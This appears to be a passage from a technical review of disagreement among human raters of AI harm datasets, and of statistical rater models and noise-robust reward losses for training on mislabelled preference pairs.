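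The figures also depend on how GPT-4o interprets the principles. GPT-4o almost never goes against its own consensus, as expected, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 go against it in 7% to 16% of cases. Some of the human rate must also come from reading the principles differently from GPT-4o. Even so, the human rate for HH-RLHF is far above the rates for the two other models and about twice the human rate for PKU-SafeRLHF. The difference between the datasets fits with how they were collected, since the PKU team used a list of harm categories and Anthropic did not.

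The reward models provide limited evidence about whether the raters were careless. If the raters went against the principles mostly through random slips, a reward model that had learned their usual standard would do so much less often, because random slips can't be predicted from the text. In HH-RLHF the rate falls only from 29% for the raters to about 22% for the reward models, and in PKU-SafeRLHF it hardly falls at all. Many of the raters' departures from the principles may follow a pattern that the reward models learned. The reward models may instead have replaced the raters' slips with errors of their own, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

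Buyl and colleagues counted how often each principle won in pairs where principles conflicted, then ranked the principles with the same logistic formula that the Bradley–Terry model uses for answers. In HH-RLHF, no principle won every time, but those against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty ranked near the top, while being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom.

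The analysis treats everyone who labeled the data as a single rater, so it doesn't necessarily show how individuals balance competing values. If a principle wins 70% of its conflicts, raters may share a compromise and weigh it case by case, or they may disagree, with 70% always following it and 30% never doing so. One label per pair isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

### Do raters' backgrounds explain their ratings?

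If values drive disagreement, facts about a rater might predict that person's ratings. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PLURIHARMS* by having 100 people in the United States rate the harm of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They had a language model write 11 versions, from harmless to plainly harmful, of each of 5,692 requests. An algorithm then picked the 150 prompts, mostly from the middle of that range.

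Raters saw one example for each end of the harm scale, with a question about the weather at the low end and a request for help with child trafficking at the high end. The researchers instructed them to use their own values and judgment for everything in between. Raters could not have disagreed by misreading a policy, since they had none, but they also lacked a shared definition of harm. They disagreed most on prompts that the researchers had designed to be moderately to fairly harmful, such as a question about which objects the academic literature mentions most often in cases of self-harm.

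One regression predicted ratings from features of the prompt, including the harmful actions it involved, their likely effects and the human values at stake. These features explained 27.3% of the variance in the ratings. Prompts that mentioned harm to children, self-harm or crime got higher ratings, while those that mentioned psychological or social harm got lower ones. A second regression used traits of the rater, such as age, education, politics and scores on psychological questionnaires. It explained 2.3% of the variance, or 6.9% when it included combinations of traits. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones.

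We shouldn't conclude that content matters twelve times as much as the person judging it. A rater's education is the same for all 150 prompts, so by itself it can only explain why some people give higher ratings on average, not why two people with the same average flag different prompts. Li and colleagues also point out that most of the variation in their data lies between prompts, which limits how much raters' traits could explain. They deliberately included prompts from harmless to extreme. A set of only borderline prompts would have less variation between prompts, so the same differences between people would make up a larger share of the total.

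Apart from a personal baseline for each rater, the first regression makes the same prediction for every rater on a given prompt. It therefore describes what raters have in common and leaves their disagreements about particular prompts unexplained, so the 27.3% doesn't measure agreement either.

The 2.3% also doesn't show that the remaining disagreement is error. Two liberal women with the same education can disagree about the heroin question for considered reasons that no questionnaire covered. Li and colleagues also found that AI models predicted a person's ratings better when given that person's other ratings than when given group averages, which suggests that raters have stable standards that aren't apparent from their backgrounds. When the researchers allowed for interactions between raters' traits and the content, they found small effects. For example, harm to children raised ratings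 by different amounts depending on the rater's political affiliation.

The 2.3% may also not be a real effect. The 15,000 ratings came from only 100 people, and the regression on traits had no separate baseline for each rater. It therefore treated each person's 150 ratings as independent evidence about that person's traits, which makes results look more statistically significant than they are. The regression also started from 13 traits, and in an ordinary regression, 13 irrelevant traits would explain about 13% of the variation between 100 people's averages by chance.

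A rough calculation puts the actual result close to that. The raters' averages had a standard deviation of about 14 points, calculated from another analysis of the same ratings. Assuming the standard deviation of all the ratings together is about 35 points, 2.3% of the total variance is about 14% of the variance between raters. There is little evidence that these traits predict which raters are strict, and the regression hardly tests whether values do.

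### When the same rater gives two answers

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether raters' labels reflect judgments they actually hold. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no settled opinion and answered because someone had asked.

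In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, one rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had formed one on the spot from whatever stood out in 14. They attributed four to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled view. Because they selected the cases for being inconsistent, the sample can't be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves. Most of the cases also concern answer quality rather than harm.

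For harm, the researchers used the PluriHarms ratings. These contain no exact repeats, so they searched for prompts with similar meanings and found seven pairs. One researcher decided that three of these pairs asked for the same thing in different words. On those three, 16.7% of raters gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to one request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. In the four pairs where one prompt seemed clearly worse, 7.9% of ratings scored the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points.

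These results depend heavily on a few prompts. The 16.7% is the average of 5% for a pair of harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs and 22% and 24% for the two technical pairs. Raters as a group also scored one reactor request 15 points higher than the other, so they may have seen a difference that the researcher did not. The paper's broader figure, that 36% of similar pairs received scores at least 15 points apart, includes the four pairs in which the scores should differ.

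### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

The most consequential claim uses a different measure of consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, they calculated

inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (average variance of equally many scores drawn at random from the same rater)

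A ratio well below 1 means the rater scores prompts on the same theme alike, while a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to how much the scores vary. The half of raters with the lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Across all raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pulls the combined labels toward leniency rather than averaging out as random noise would.

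The correlation is strong, but the ratio probably doesn't measure inconsistency. The prompts on each theme range from mild to severe by design. Suppose five prompts about self-harm become steadily worse. One rater scores them 85, 90, 90, 95 and 100, and another scores them 5, 30, 50, 75 and 100. The second rater's scores vary much more and average lower, but that rater may well have read the prompts more carefully. If both give low scores to harmless themes, the first rater will look more consistent by this ratio, despite responding mainly to the topic. The correlation may therefore show that people who judge by topic are stricter, which is a difference in standards.

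Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for traits that predict a high ratio and found almost none. Their estimates suggest why screening raters would be difficult. Of the variation their model attributes to themes, raters and chance, about half is between themes and only about 11% is between raters. A rater who looks inconsistent on one theme often looks consistent on another.

The finding that filtering out inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of majority labels comes from a simulation. It repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, counting a score above 50 as harmful, first from all raters, then from the more consistent half, and then from the less consistent half. The detailed results list 17 flips out of 150 with the more consistent half and 11 with the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure probably comes from adding these together, which gives 28 flips, or 18.7%. If so, removing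 the inconsistent raters flips only about 11% of labels.

Even 11% would be a large change, but more accurate labels are only one possible explanation. The filter keeps the stricter half of the raters, so some prompts near the threshold will become "harmful". Ghafouri and colleagues don't report a comparison with a randomly chosen half, which would show how many flips come from chance alone. They also didn't train a reward model on the filtered data, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one. A developer who used this filter for quality control might be adopting a stricter standard without intending to.

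### Separating error from a stable standard

A more direct test is to show raters some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, which raises the cost by about the same percentage.

Suppose each rater has a settled safe/unsafe verdict on every item and records the wrong one with probability *e*. The rater will then give the same label twice with probability (1 − e)² + e². If raters match their own earlier labels 82% of the time, e is 10%. Two different raters who share a verdict would also match 82% of the time, and two who hold opposite verdicts would match 18% of the time, when exactly one of them slips. If two raters actually agree on 60% of items, a typical rate in the datasets above, then

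0.60 = 0.82s + 0.18(1 − s)

where s is the share of items on which they hold the same verdict. This gives s = 0.66. In this invented case, raters hold different settled verdicts on about a third of items, and random error explains much less of their disagreement. If raters matched their own labels only 60% of the time, the same calculation would give s = 1, and error alone could explain everything.

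Raters who are retested may remember their first labels, which makes them look more reliable than they are. A rater who always judges the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply will give perfectly consistent labels, although they are wrong. Retesting also can't distinguish an unclear rule from different values, because raters can be equally consistent in both cases. To distinguish them, a developer can clarify the rule and ask the same raters to label the items again. If their labels then agree, the old wording probably caused the disagreement. But raters can follow a rule they think is wrong, so matching labels show only that they understood the new wording, and they may still disagree with its definition of harm.

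## What can a statistical model of raters recover from conflicting labels?

Relabeling items under a clearer rule costs money, and developers often have only the labels they already collected. A rater model is meant to recover more from those labels than a vote count can. It specifies how likely a rater is to give each label, depending on the item and the rater. Developers can then fit the model to the recorded labels to estimate which items are harmful and how each rater tends to err. Rater models differ mainly in which parameters they allow to vary.

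### Error rates shared by all raters

The simplest model assumes that every item is either harmful or safe, and that every rater records the wrong label with the same probability e, the flip rate. Let π be the share of items that are harmful. If k of n raters call an item harmful, the odds of harm (the probability that it is harmful divided by the probability that it is safe) are

odds = π/(1 − π) × ((1 − e)/e)^(2k − n)

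This model uses only the margin of the vote, so it departs from the majority only when harm is rare or very common. Suppose 20% of items are harmful and raters err 25% of the time. Two "harmful" votes out of three raise the odds of harm from 0.25 to 0.75, so the item is still more likely safe than harmful. If raters err only 10% of the time, the same votes give odds of 2.25, or a 69% probability of harm.

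This model attributes all disagreement to error. In DisaBench, pairs of raters disagreed on 27.2% of answers. A flip rate of 16% reproduces that figure, but the match doesn't establish whether the raters made mistakes or held different views about pity and stereotypes.

A second version has separate rates for missed harm and false alarms. If every rater has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95, a "harmful" vote multiplies the odds of harm by 0.6/0.05 = 12, and a "safe" vote multiplies them by 0.4/0.95 = 0.42. It takes almost three "safe" votes to cancel one "harmful" vote, which makes sense if raters often miss harm but rarely raise false alarms. The DICES questionnaire could produce the opposite pattern. If occasional slips on its 16 questions make a rater flag 28% of safe conversations, that rater's flag can multiply the odds by at most 3.6.

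### A confusion matrix for each rater

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model for estimating patients' true responses from recorded answers. It describes each rater j's errors with a separate confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities θⱼ(k | c) that the rater records label k when the true label is c. For safe/unsafe labels, the table reduces to the rater's sensitivity and specificity. With more labels, it also shows which ones the rater mixes up.

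If ℓᵢⱼ is the label that rater j gave item i, the likelihood of the whole dataset is

L = ∏ᵢ Σ_c π_c ∏ⱼ θⱼ(ℓᵢⱼ | c)

The likelihood of one item's votes is a sum over the possible true labels. The term for label c is the share of items with that label, π_c, multiplied by the probability of each vote the item received if c is the true label. The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these sums across items.

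If developers knew the true labels, they could find each rater's error rates by counting. If they knew the error rates, they could calculate the probability of each true label. They know neither, so Dawid and Skene used the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm, which starts from a guess, usually the vote shares, and alternates between two steps:

1. **E-step:** hold the error rates fixed and calculate the probability qᵢ(c) that item i has true label c. This is π_c ∏ⱼ θⱼ(ℓᵢⱼ | c), divided by the sum of the same expression over all possible labels.
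2. **M-step:** hold those probabilities fixed and recount. The new π_c is the average of qᵢ(c) over all items. The new θⱼ(k | c) is the sum of qᵢ(c) over the items that rater j labeled k, divided by its sum over all the items that rater j labeled.

No round of the algorithm can lower the likelihood, and it stops when the estimates stop changing. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) notes that this guarantees only a local optimum, so a different starting guess may lead to different answers.

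Suppose the algorithm has already estimated the error rates of three raters. Two are lenient, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95, and one is careful, with 0.9 and 0.98. The prior probability of harm is 0.2. The lenient raters call an answer safe and the careful rater calls it harmful. The two products are

harmful: 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.0288

safe: 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.0144

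The posterior probability of harm is 0.0288 / (0.0288 + 0.0144), or about 0.67, which goes against the 2–1 majority for "safe". The lenient raters miss 40% of harmful answers, so their "safe" votes are weak evidence. The careful rater flags only 2% of safe answers, so their "harmful" vote multiplies the odds by 45. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (Liu and Wang, 2019) uses logarithms to write the same calculation as a weighted vote. The prior contributes −1.39, each "safe" vote −0.87 and the "harmful" vote +3.81, which sum to just above zero.

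The result depends heavily on the careful rater's specificity. If it were 0.95 instead of 0.98, the posterior would fall to 0.44 and the majority label would stand.

### When the third rater has a different standard

In practice, the algorithm has to estimate each rater's error rates from the same votes. It scores raters against a consensus they produced themselves, which works badly for anyone whose standard differs from the rest.

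An invented panel of three raters labels 1,000 answers. All three consider 200 answers harmful and 650 safe. The other 150 resemble the advice on safer injection, and only the third rater considers them harmful. Each rater mislabels 5% of answers by their own standard, so all three are equally careful. With enough data, the best-fitting solution takes the first two raters' standard as the truth. The third rater's specificity is then estimated at 0.78, against 0.95 for the other two, because the model counts nearly all of the third rater's flags on the 150 contested answers as false alarms. When only the third rater flags one of those answers, its posterior probability of harm is 0.3%.

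The votes are the same as in the previous example, two "safe" and one "harmful", but the posterior is 0.3% instead of 67%. If the panel had two strict raters and one lenient rater, the model would classify the contested answers as harmful. It would estimate the lenient rater's sensitivity at 0.56, close to that of the lenient raters above. A rater can therefore have low estimated sensitivity either because they overlook harm or because they define it more narrowly.

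The first assumption behind this failure is that every item has one true label. A model that assumes this can only treat a consistent difference in raters' standards as error.

The second assumption is that raters' errors are independent once the true label is known. This makes the model overconfident on large panels. Even if each vote shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, a 40–30 split gives odds of 58 to 1. Those odds are reasonable if the 70 raters are independently judging the same fact, but not if 40 share one view and 30 share another.

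Raters who share a minority standard also break the independence assumption, because they give the same supposedly wrong labels to the same items. Traganitis and Giannakis look for raters whose pattern of agreement doesn't fit the Dawid–Skene model and classify them as adversaries, who may be working together. Their method could therefore flag raters who sincerely hold a minority view. To decide which group is honest, it needs either one trusted rater or the assumption that most raters are honest. For harm labels, choosing the trusted rater also means choosing which standard of harm to treat as correct.

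Working conditions can also produce shared errors. Dawid–Skene assumes that a rater behaves the same way throughout, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers labels distorted by changes in a rater's state, including changes that affect many raters alike. If a whole team is rushed, its members may agree on the same wrong labels, and the model will count their agreement as evidence that the labels are correct.

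### How many ratings does the model need?

Parameters are identifiable if only one set of values fits the data when the data are unlimited. Two raters giving safe/unsafe labels can produce four combinations of votes. The frequencies of these combinations must add up to 100%, so only three can vary independently. The Dawid–Skene model has five parameters: the share of harmful items and two error rates for each rater. Many sets of values therefore fit equally well.

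Three raters supply seven numbers, just enough to estimate the model's seven parameters if the raters label the same items and each rater's labels carry some information about the truth. That leaves no data for testing the model. In the invented panel above, Dawid–Skene fits the votes perfectly, so no measure of fit would reveal that the third rater has a different standard.

Even with many raters, the labels alone do not determine which class is harmful. Swapping the two classes and adjusting every rate to match gives the same likelihood, but raters who were usually right would then count as usually wrong. Analysts rule out the swapped solution by assuming that raters do better than chance.

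On large projects, few groups of three raters have many items in common, so it is hard to estimate how often each combination of three labels occurs. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) shows that data on pairs of raters can be enough if, for each label, some rater almost never applies it wrongly. Nobody needs to know who that rater is, but the others must have labeled some of the same items. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest assigning work so that every pair of raters shares a certain number of items. Halving the error in a pair's estimated frequencies takes about four times as many shared items.

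A statistical model of raters recovers nothing when each item has only one label. As *End-to-End Annotator Bias Approximation on Crowdsourced Single-Label Sentiment Analysis* (2021) points out, the Dawid–Skene estimate is then just the recorded label. If the algorithm starts from the recorded labels, the first M-step gives every rater a perfect score, and later iterations change nothing. The method therefore cannot be used on Anthropic's 2022 harmlessness comparisons, which have one label each.

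A rater's error rates are also hard to estimate from few labels. Suppose the careful rater in the worked example labeled 50 items, of which 40 were safe. A specificity of 0.98 would produce 0.8 false alarms on average, and 0.95 would produce 2. These are hard to tell apart, even for someone who knows the true labels, yet the model would overturn the majority at one value and not the other. Sensitivity is even harder to estimate when harm is rare. If 2% of items are harmful, 50 labels include about one harmful item.

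Partial pooling makes such estimates steadier by pulling them toward the average of all raters. Suppose the average sensitivity is 0.8, and the model gives that average the weight of ten harmful items. A rater who caught 5 of 10 harmful items gets an estimate of (5 + 8)/(10 + 10) = 0.65, while one who caught 500 of 1,000 gets 0.50. Pooling keeps a few unlucky labels from distorting a new rater's estimate, but it also makes a new rater with an unusual standard look more typical than they are.

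Liu and Wang reduce the number of new labels needed in another way. They train a simple model to imitate each rater, predict how every rater would label a new item, and use the few real labels to correct the predictions. On several datasets, they needed only 0.1 new labels per item to come close to the accuracy of having everyone label everything. The method first needs a trained rater model and a set of past labels. It estimates the score that the whole pool of raters would give an item. If that score is an unweighted vote, estimating it makes sense even when the item has no single true label.

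### Difficult items and strict raters

Dawid–Skene assumes that a rater has the same error rates on every item of a class, so a bomb recipe is treated as no easier to recognize than a borderline answer about drugs. If items differ in difficulty, raters tend to make mistakes on the same ones, which again breaks the independence assumption. Suppose three raters each err on 2% of easy items and 38% of hard ones, independently within each group, and there are equal numbers of each. Their average error rate is 20%, so if their errors were independent across all items, all three would be wrong on 0.8% of them, but the true figure is 2.7%.

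Some models add a difficulty for each item. Another approach drops the two classes and places each answer on a continuous scale of harmfulness:

P(rater j calls answer i harmful) = σ(aⱼ(hᵢ − sⱼ))

Here hᵢ is the answer's harmfulness, sⱼ is the rater's threshold, and aⱼ measures how sharply the rater separates answers above and below that threshold. Suppose a strict rater has a threshold of 0 and a lenient rater has a threshold of 2, with a = 2 for both. They almost always agree on an answer with harmfulness 4 or −2. On an answer with harmfulness 1, the strict rater says "harmful" 88% of the time and the lenient rater 12%. The difference in thresholds accounts for their disagreement without implying that either rater is unreliable.

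Researchers in educational and psychological testing have long used models of this kind, known as Rasch models. A recent one, the *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), estimates how well each item and each rater discriminates, along with each rater's severity and biases toward particular subjects. In its example data, one rater had the lowest discrimination and the most variable biases, with nearly three times the variance of any other rater. A developer might retrain such a rater but not one who was only strict.

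These models can recover how the answers rank in harmfulness and how far apart the raters' thresholds are. They can't determine where "harmful" should begin, because adding the same number to every answer's harmfulness h and every rater's threshold s changes no prediction. Someone has to choose a threshold to turn the scale into a safe/unsafe label.

### What multilevel models found in DICES

A multilevel model estimates effects for raters, groups and items together, with partial pooling. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted several to 101,286 DICES ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 people. In simplified form, the score that rater j gives conversation i is

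zᵢⱼ = α + uⱼ + vᵢ + βxⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where uⱼ is the rater's strictness, vᵢ is how unsafe the conversation seems to raters in general, xⱼ describes the rater's demographic group and εᵢⱼ is everything else. Two cutoffs divide the score into "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe".

Raters differed almost as much as conversations did. In the model without demographics, the standard deviation was about 0.89 between conversations and 0.85 between raters, converted from the odds ratios that Homan and colleagues report. If a typical rater has a 30% chance of calling a conversation unsafe, a rater one standard deviation stricter would have a 63% chance, and one who is one standard deviation more lenient would have a 9% chance. With panels of three to five people, the label on such a conversation depends heavily on who is on the panel. A multilevel model can correct for this by estimating what the average rater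 would have said.

A rough calculation from the same estimates attributes 32% of the variance to conversations, 28% to raters and 40% to neither. That 40% combines accidental errors with real disagreements about particular conversations. The model can't separate the two because it gives each rater a single level of strictness across all subjects, and separating them would require repeat ratings.

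In Homan and colleagues' models, most of the variation in strictness remained between raters with the same recorded background. The standard deviation between raters should shrink if demographics explain who is strict, but it was 0.85 without demographics, 0.90 with them and 0.81 when the model also included interactions with race. Homan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that demographics play a powerful role. Demographic factors and the phase of data collection together explained 28% to 30% of the variance in their models of the full data, but phase had the largest effect, and the phases differed in their conversations as well as their raters.

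Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, found much the same with separate models. In DICES-990, adding age, gender and ethnicity reduced the variance between raters by only 7.4%, and adding raters' cultural zones, based on the World Values Survey, reduced it by 7.6%. The average reductions across eight datasets were about 5% each. Most of these effects were statistically significant, so groups differ in strictness, but the differences between individuals are much larger.

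Some group effects in the first study appeared only for combinations of race and gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Younger raters also gave more "unsafe" ratings. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that age had no significant effect on agreement in DICES-350. These results are compatible because a group can be stricter on average without its members agreeing about which conversations are unsafe.

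Homan and colleagues also let the effect of a conversation's expert-assigned harm severity vary by rater. The average effect was about 0.46 on the model's scale, with a standard deviation between raters of only 0.16, so nearly everyone gave more "unsafe" ratings as severity rose. Raters differed much more in their thresholds. These results support modeling raters as having different thresholds on a shared scale, at least for severity overall.

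The data may understate how much raters differ. The team excluded 31 people after a manual check, and one reason for checking someone was an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters. The manual check may have spared people with considered minority views, but the disagreement criterion would have flagged them along with careless raters.

### Rater reliability in preference learning

Preference pairs need a different model, because raters compare two answers instead of classifying one. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add a reliability βⱼ for each rater to the Bradley–Terry model:

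P(rater j prefers w to l) = σ(βⱼ(r(w) − r(l)))

A reliability of 1 describes an ideal rater, 0 a rater who chooses at random, and −1 an "adversarial" rater who tends to choose the worse answer. An EM algorithm estimates the rewards and reliabilities together. It reportedly outperforms several earlier methods and still works well when many raters choose at random.

An older model, Crowd-BT, instead assumes that a rater reverses the Bradley–Terry choice with a fixed probability. If that probability is 20%, the rater picks the worse answer about a fifth of the time even when the difference is obvious. In the newer model, a rater with a positive β makes fewer mistakes as the difference grows, which seems more realistic for someone who is trying.

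The model's predictions stay the same if every reward is doubled and every rater's reliability, β, is halved, so it can estimate reliability only relative to a chosen scale for the rewards. They also stay the same if the signs of all the rewards and all the βs are reversed. Differences in values are again a problem, because a rater who agrees with the others on half of the pairs and consistently reverses their choice on similar pairs in the other half will get a β near 0, the same as someone who never read the answers.

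Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, build rater reliability into DPO and related training methods. Let p be the probability that the language model being trained assigns to the recorded preference, and ηⱼ the estimated share of rater j's labels that are correct. The E-step calculates the probability that this label is correct:

w = pηⱼ / (pηⱼ + (1 − p)(1 − ηⱼ))

Training then gives weight w to the recorded preference and 1 − w to its reverse, and ηⱼ becomes the average w over rater j's labels. If p is 0.2, a label from a rater with η = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.69, while the same label from a rater with η = 0.6 gets 0.27, so training gives more weight to the reverse preference in the second case.

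The method works with one label per pair because it compares that label with the language model's prediction. But it also gives less weight to raters who disagree with the model. Cao and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers each rater's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences, and they acknowledge that it might fail with a badly misaligned model. When they added random errors to copies of a dataset, the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. Random errors are an easy case, though, and the test doesn't show what happens to raters who consistently apply a minority standard.

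The method did improve models trained on MultiPref, a set of general preferences from 227 human raters. Cao and colleagues measured length-adjusted win rates against reference answers on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as the judge. The win rate rose from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1% with their method for Llama-3-8B, and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. The method estimated that most raters were highly reliable, and it gave less weight to the labels of a smaller group. It is unknown whether the raters in that group were careless or looked for different qualities in an answer.

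It is also unclear how much estimating each rater's reliability contributed. The largest gain for DPO, a rise in win rate from 28.5% to 35.5%, came from a different dataset with no information about raters, where Cao and colleagues treated all labels as one person's. That gain must come from giving less weight to labels that are implausible under the model. It was also smaller with the seven other settings they tried, which gave win rates between 30.1% and 33.4%. A higher win rate on general requests is weak evidence about harm, where the labels that are implausible under a model may be the ones that would correct it.

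*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes measuring raters' reliability without comparing them to each other. It scores each rater on whether their answers stay the same over time, under different wording and in a different order, then multiplies their part of the reward model's loss by that score. Developers could average the checks or use the lowest result, in which case failing one check would be enough to lose weight. A rater who consistently holds an unpopular view of harm would keep full weight, but so would one who consistently misunderstands the task.

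## What do mislabelled pairs do to a reward model, and can the loss correct for them?

Most of the rater models above need several labels per pair, or at least a record of who gave which label. A developer with neither can train on the labels unchanged and hope the errors average out, or change the loss to allow for them. Both approaches work much better when errors are random across pairs than when they depend on what the answers contain.

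### How random flips shrink the reward

Suppose raters prefer the less harmful answer with probability p, and a slip then reverses the recorded choice with probability e, whatever the pair. The dataset lists the less harmful answer as preferred if the rater chose it and didn't slip, or chose the other answer and did:

observed preference = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

A Bradley–Terry reward model fits the observed preference, so it learns a reward gap of ln(observed / (1 − observed)). With a true gap of 2, the true preference p is 0.88. If the label flip rate e is 0.2, the observed preference is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88, or about 0.73, and the learned gap is only 0.99. At that flip rate, the observed preference can't exceed 0.8 however large the true gap is, so the gap learned from that pair's labels can't exceed ln 4, or about 1.39.

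The smaller gap then weakens the training of the language model. With a penalty of strength β, training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(gap/β). The values in the table are for a true gap of 2, β = 0.5, and a language model that gives only two answers, equally often before training.

| Flip rate e | Observed preference | Learned gap | Highest possible gap | Harmful answer after training |
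|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 2.00 | none | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.42 | 2.20 | 5.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.39 | 12.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 22.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 35.1% |

Flipped labels do the most damage when the two answers differ most. With a true gap of 4, clean labels would reduce the harmful answer to about 1 in 3,000 responses. With 20% of labels flipped, the learned gap is 1.32 and the language model still gives the harmful answer 6.7% of the time. Halving β would almost exactly undo the damage for the gap of 2, but for the gap of 4 the harmful answer would still appear about 15 times as often as with clean labels. The weaker penalty would also give the language model more room to exploit other errors in the reward model.

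Given enough data, random flips at a rate below 50% do not change which of two answers has the higher reward. The size of the gap between their rewards also depends on which other comparisons are in the dataset. Suppose three answers have true rewards spaced 2 apart and 20% of labels are flipped. Labels comparing neighboring answers imply a distance of 1.97 between the two extremes, while labels comparing the extremes directly imply 1.32. A reward model gives each answer a single number, so if it is trained on both kinds of comparison, the distance it learns falls between these two values.

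### When errors depend on the content

Suppose a user says they have had several drinks and asks about a headache. One answer recommends a painkiller that is dangerous with alcohol, and the other suggests water and rest. If 60% of raters miss the danger and choose the first answer because it seems more caring, the observed preference for the safe answer is 0.4. The learned gap is ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, which has the wrong sign. With β = 0.5, the language model would give the dangerous answer 69% of the time.

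Hiring more raters of the same kind doesn't help, because their labels would only establish more precisely that 60% choose the dangerous answer. Taking a majority vote makes the labels worse, because the majority of a large panel would almost always choose the dangerous answer.

The average error rate can hide such pairs. If they make up 5% of a dataset and raters err on 10% of the rest, the overall rate is 12.5%, which looks tolerable. Real data may contain many of them. In DICES, the experts called 30% of conversations unsafe that the crowd's majority called safe. If the experts were right, the crowd's errors were far from random, as they would also be if careless raters tend to be lenient.

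### Three ways to change the loss

The usual loss on a pair is L(w, l) = −log σ(r(w) − r(l)), where w is the answer recorded as preferred and l is the other. Reversing the label gives L(l, w). Researchers have combined both losses in different ways to allow for flipped labels.

**Label smoothing**, known as conservative DPO or cDPO when applied to DPO, treats every label as slightly uncertain:

L_smooth = (1 − e) L(w, l) + e L(l, w)

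On a single pair, this loss is lowest at a gap of ln((1 − e)/e), so the reward model can't become arbitrarily confident in any one label. That helps if the model would otherwise memorize mistakes. But smoothing adds to the shrinkage instead of undoing it, because averaged over many labels, it has the same effect as a second round of random flips at rate e. In the example with a true gap of 2 and 20% flips, it reduces the learned gap from 0.99 to 0.56.

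**Robust DPO** subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use

L_robust = [(1 − e) L(w, l) − e L(l, w)] / (1 − 2e)

To see why this works, let L be the loss on the correct label and L′ the loss on its reverse. With probability 1 − e the label is correct and contributes (1 − e)L − eL′. With probability e it is reversed and contributes (1 − e)L′ − eL. Averaging the two cases by their probabilities cancels the L′ terms and leaves (1 − 2e)L. Dividing by 1 − 2e gives exactly the loss on clean labels, and the learned gap returns to 2.

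Correcting for mislabelled pairs with the robust loss makes training less stable. Each loss pushes a pair's two rewards apart with a force that depends on the current gap between them. At e = 0.2 and a gap of 0, the force is 0.50 for the ordinary loss, 0.30 with smoothing and 0.83 with the robust loss. At a gap of 3, the forces are 0.05, −0.15 and 0.38, so smoothing pulls the rewards back together, while the robust loss pushes them apart at any gap. If each pair has one label and the reward model is flexible enough to fit them all, the robust loss has no minimum, and only early stopping or some other restraint keeps the gaps finite. When a label is wrong, the robust loss also pushes harder in the wrong direction than the other two losses, and correct labels must outweigh those pushes.

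Robust DPO corrects the loss for flipped labels, but it requires more data. For a simplified class of models whose training answers cover the relevant features well, Chowdhury and colleagues show that it needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as DPO on clean labels, where e is the fraction of labels flipped. The factor is 2.8 at 20% flips, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. By this estimate, 20,000 pairs with 40% flips are about as useful as 800 clean ones.

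A simpler correction keeps the ordinary likelihood but assumes that each label is flipped with probability e, so the loss becomes −log[(1 − e)σ(gap) + eσ(−gap)]. The loss on a single label can't exceed −log e, so a label that the reward model strongly contradicts has little influence. With enough data, the loss is lowest at the correct gap, which is what matters for the reward, even though its average differs from the clean loss. Chowdhury and colleagues object to the loss because of this difference, which they call bias.

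**Symmetric losses** don't require an estimate of e. They have the property that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K for every gap z. One example is the sigmoid loss, ℓ(z) = σ(−z). With random flips, the average loss is

(1 − e)ℓ(z) + eℓ(−z) = (1 − 2e)ℓ(z) + eK

The flips only rescale the loss and add a constant, so the same reward model minimizes it with or without them, as long as e is below 0.5. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to reward models and to a variant of DPO.

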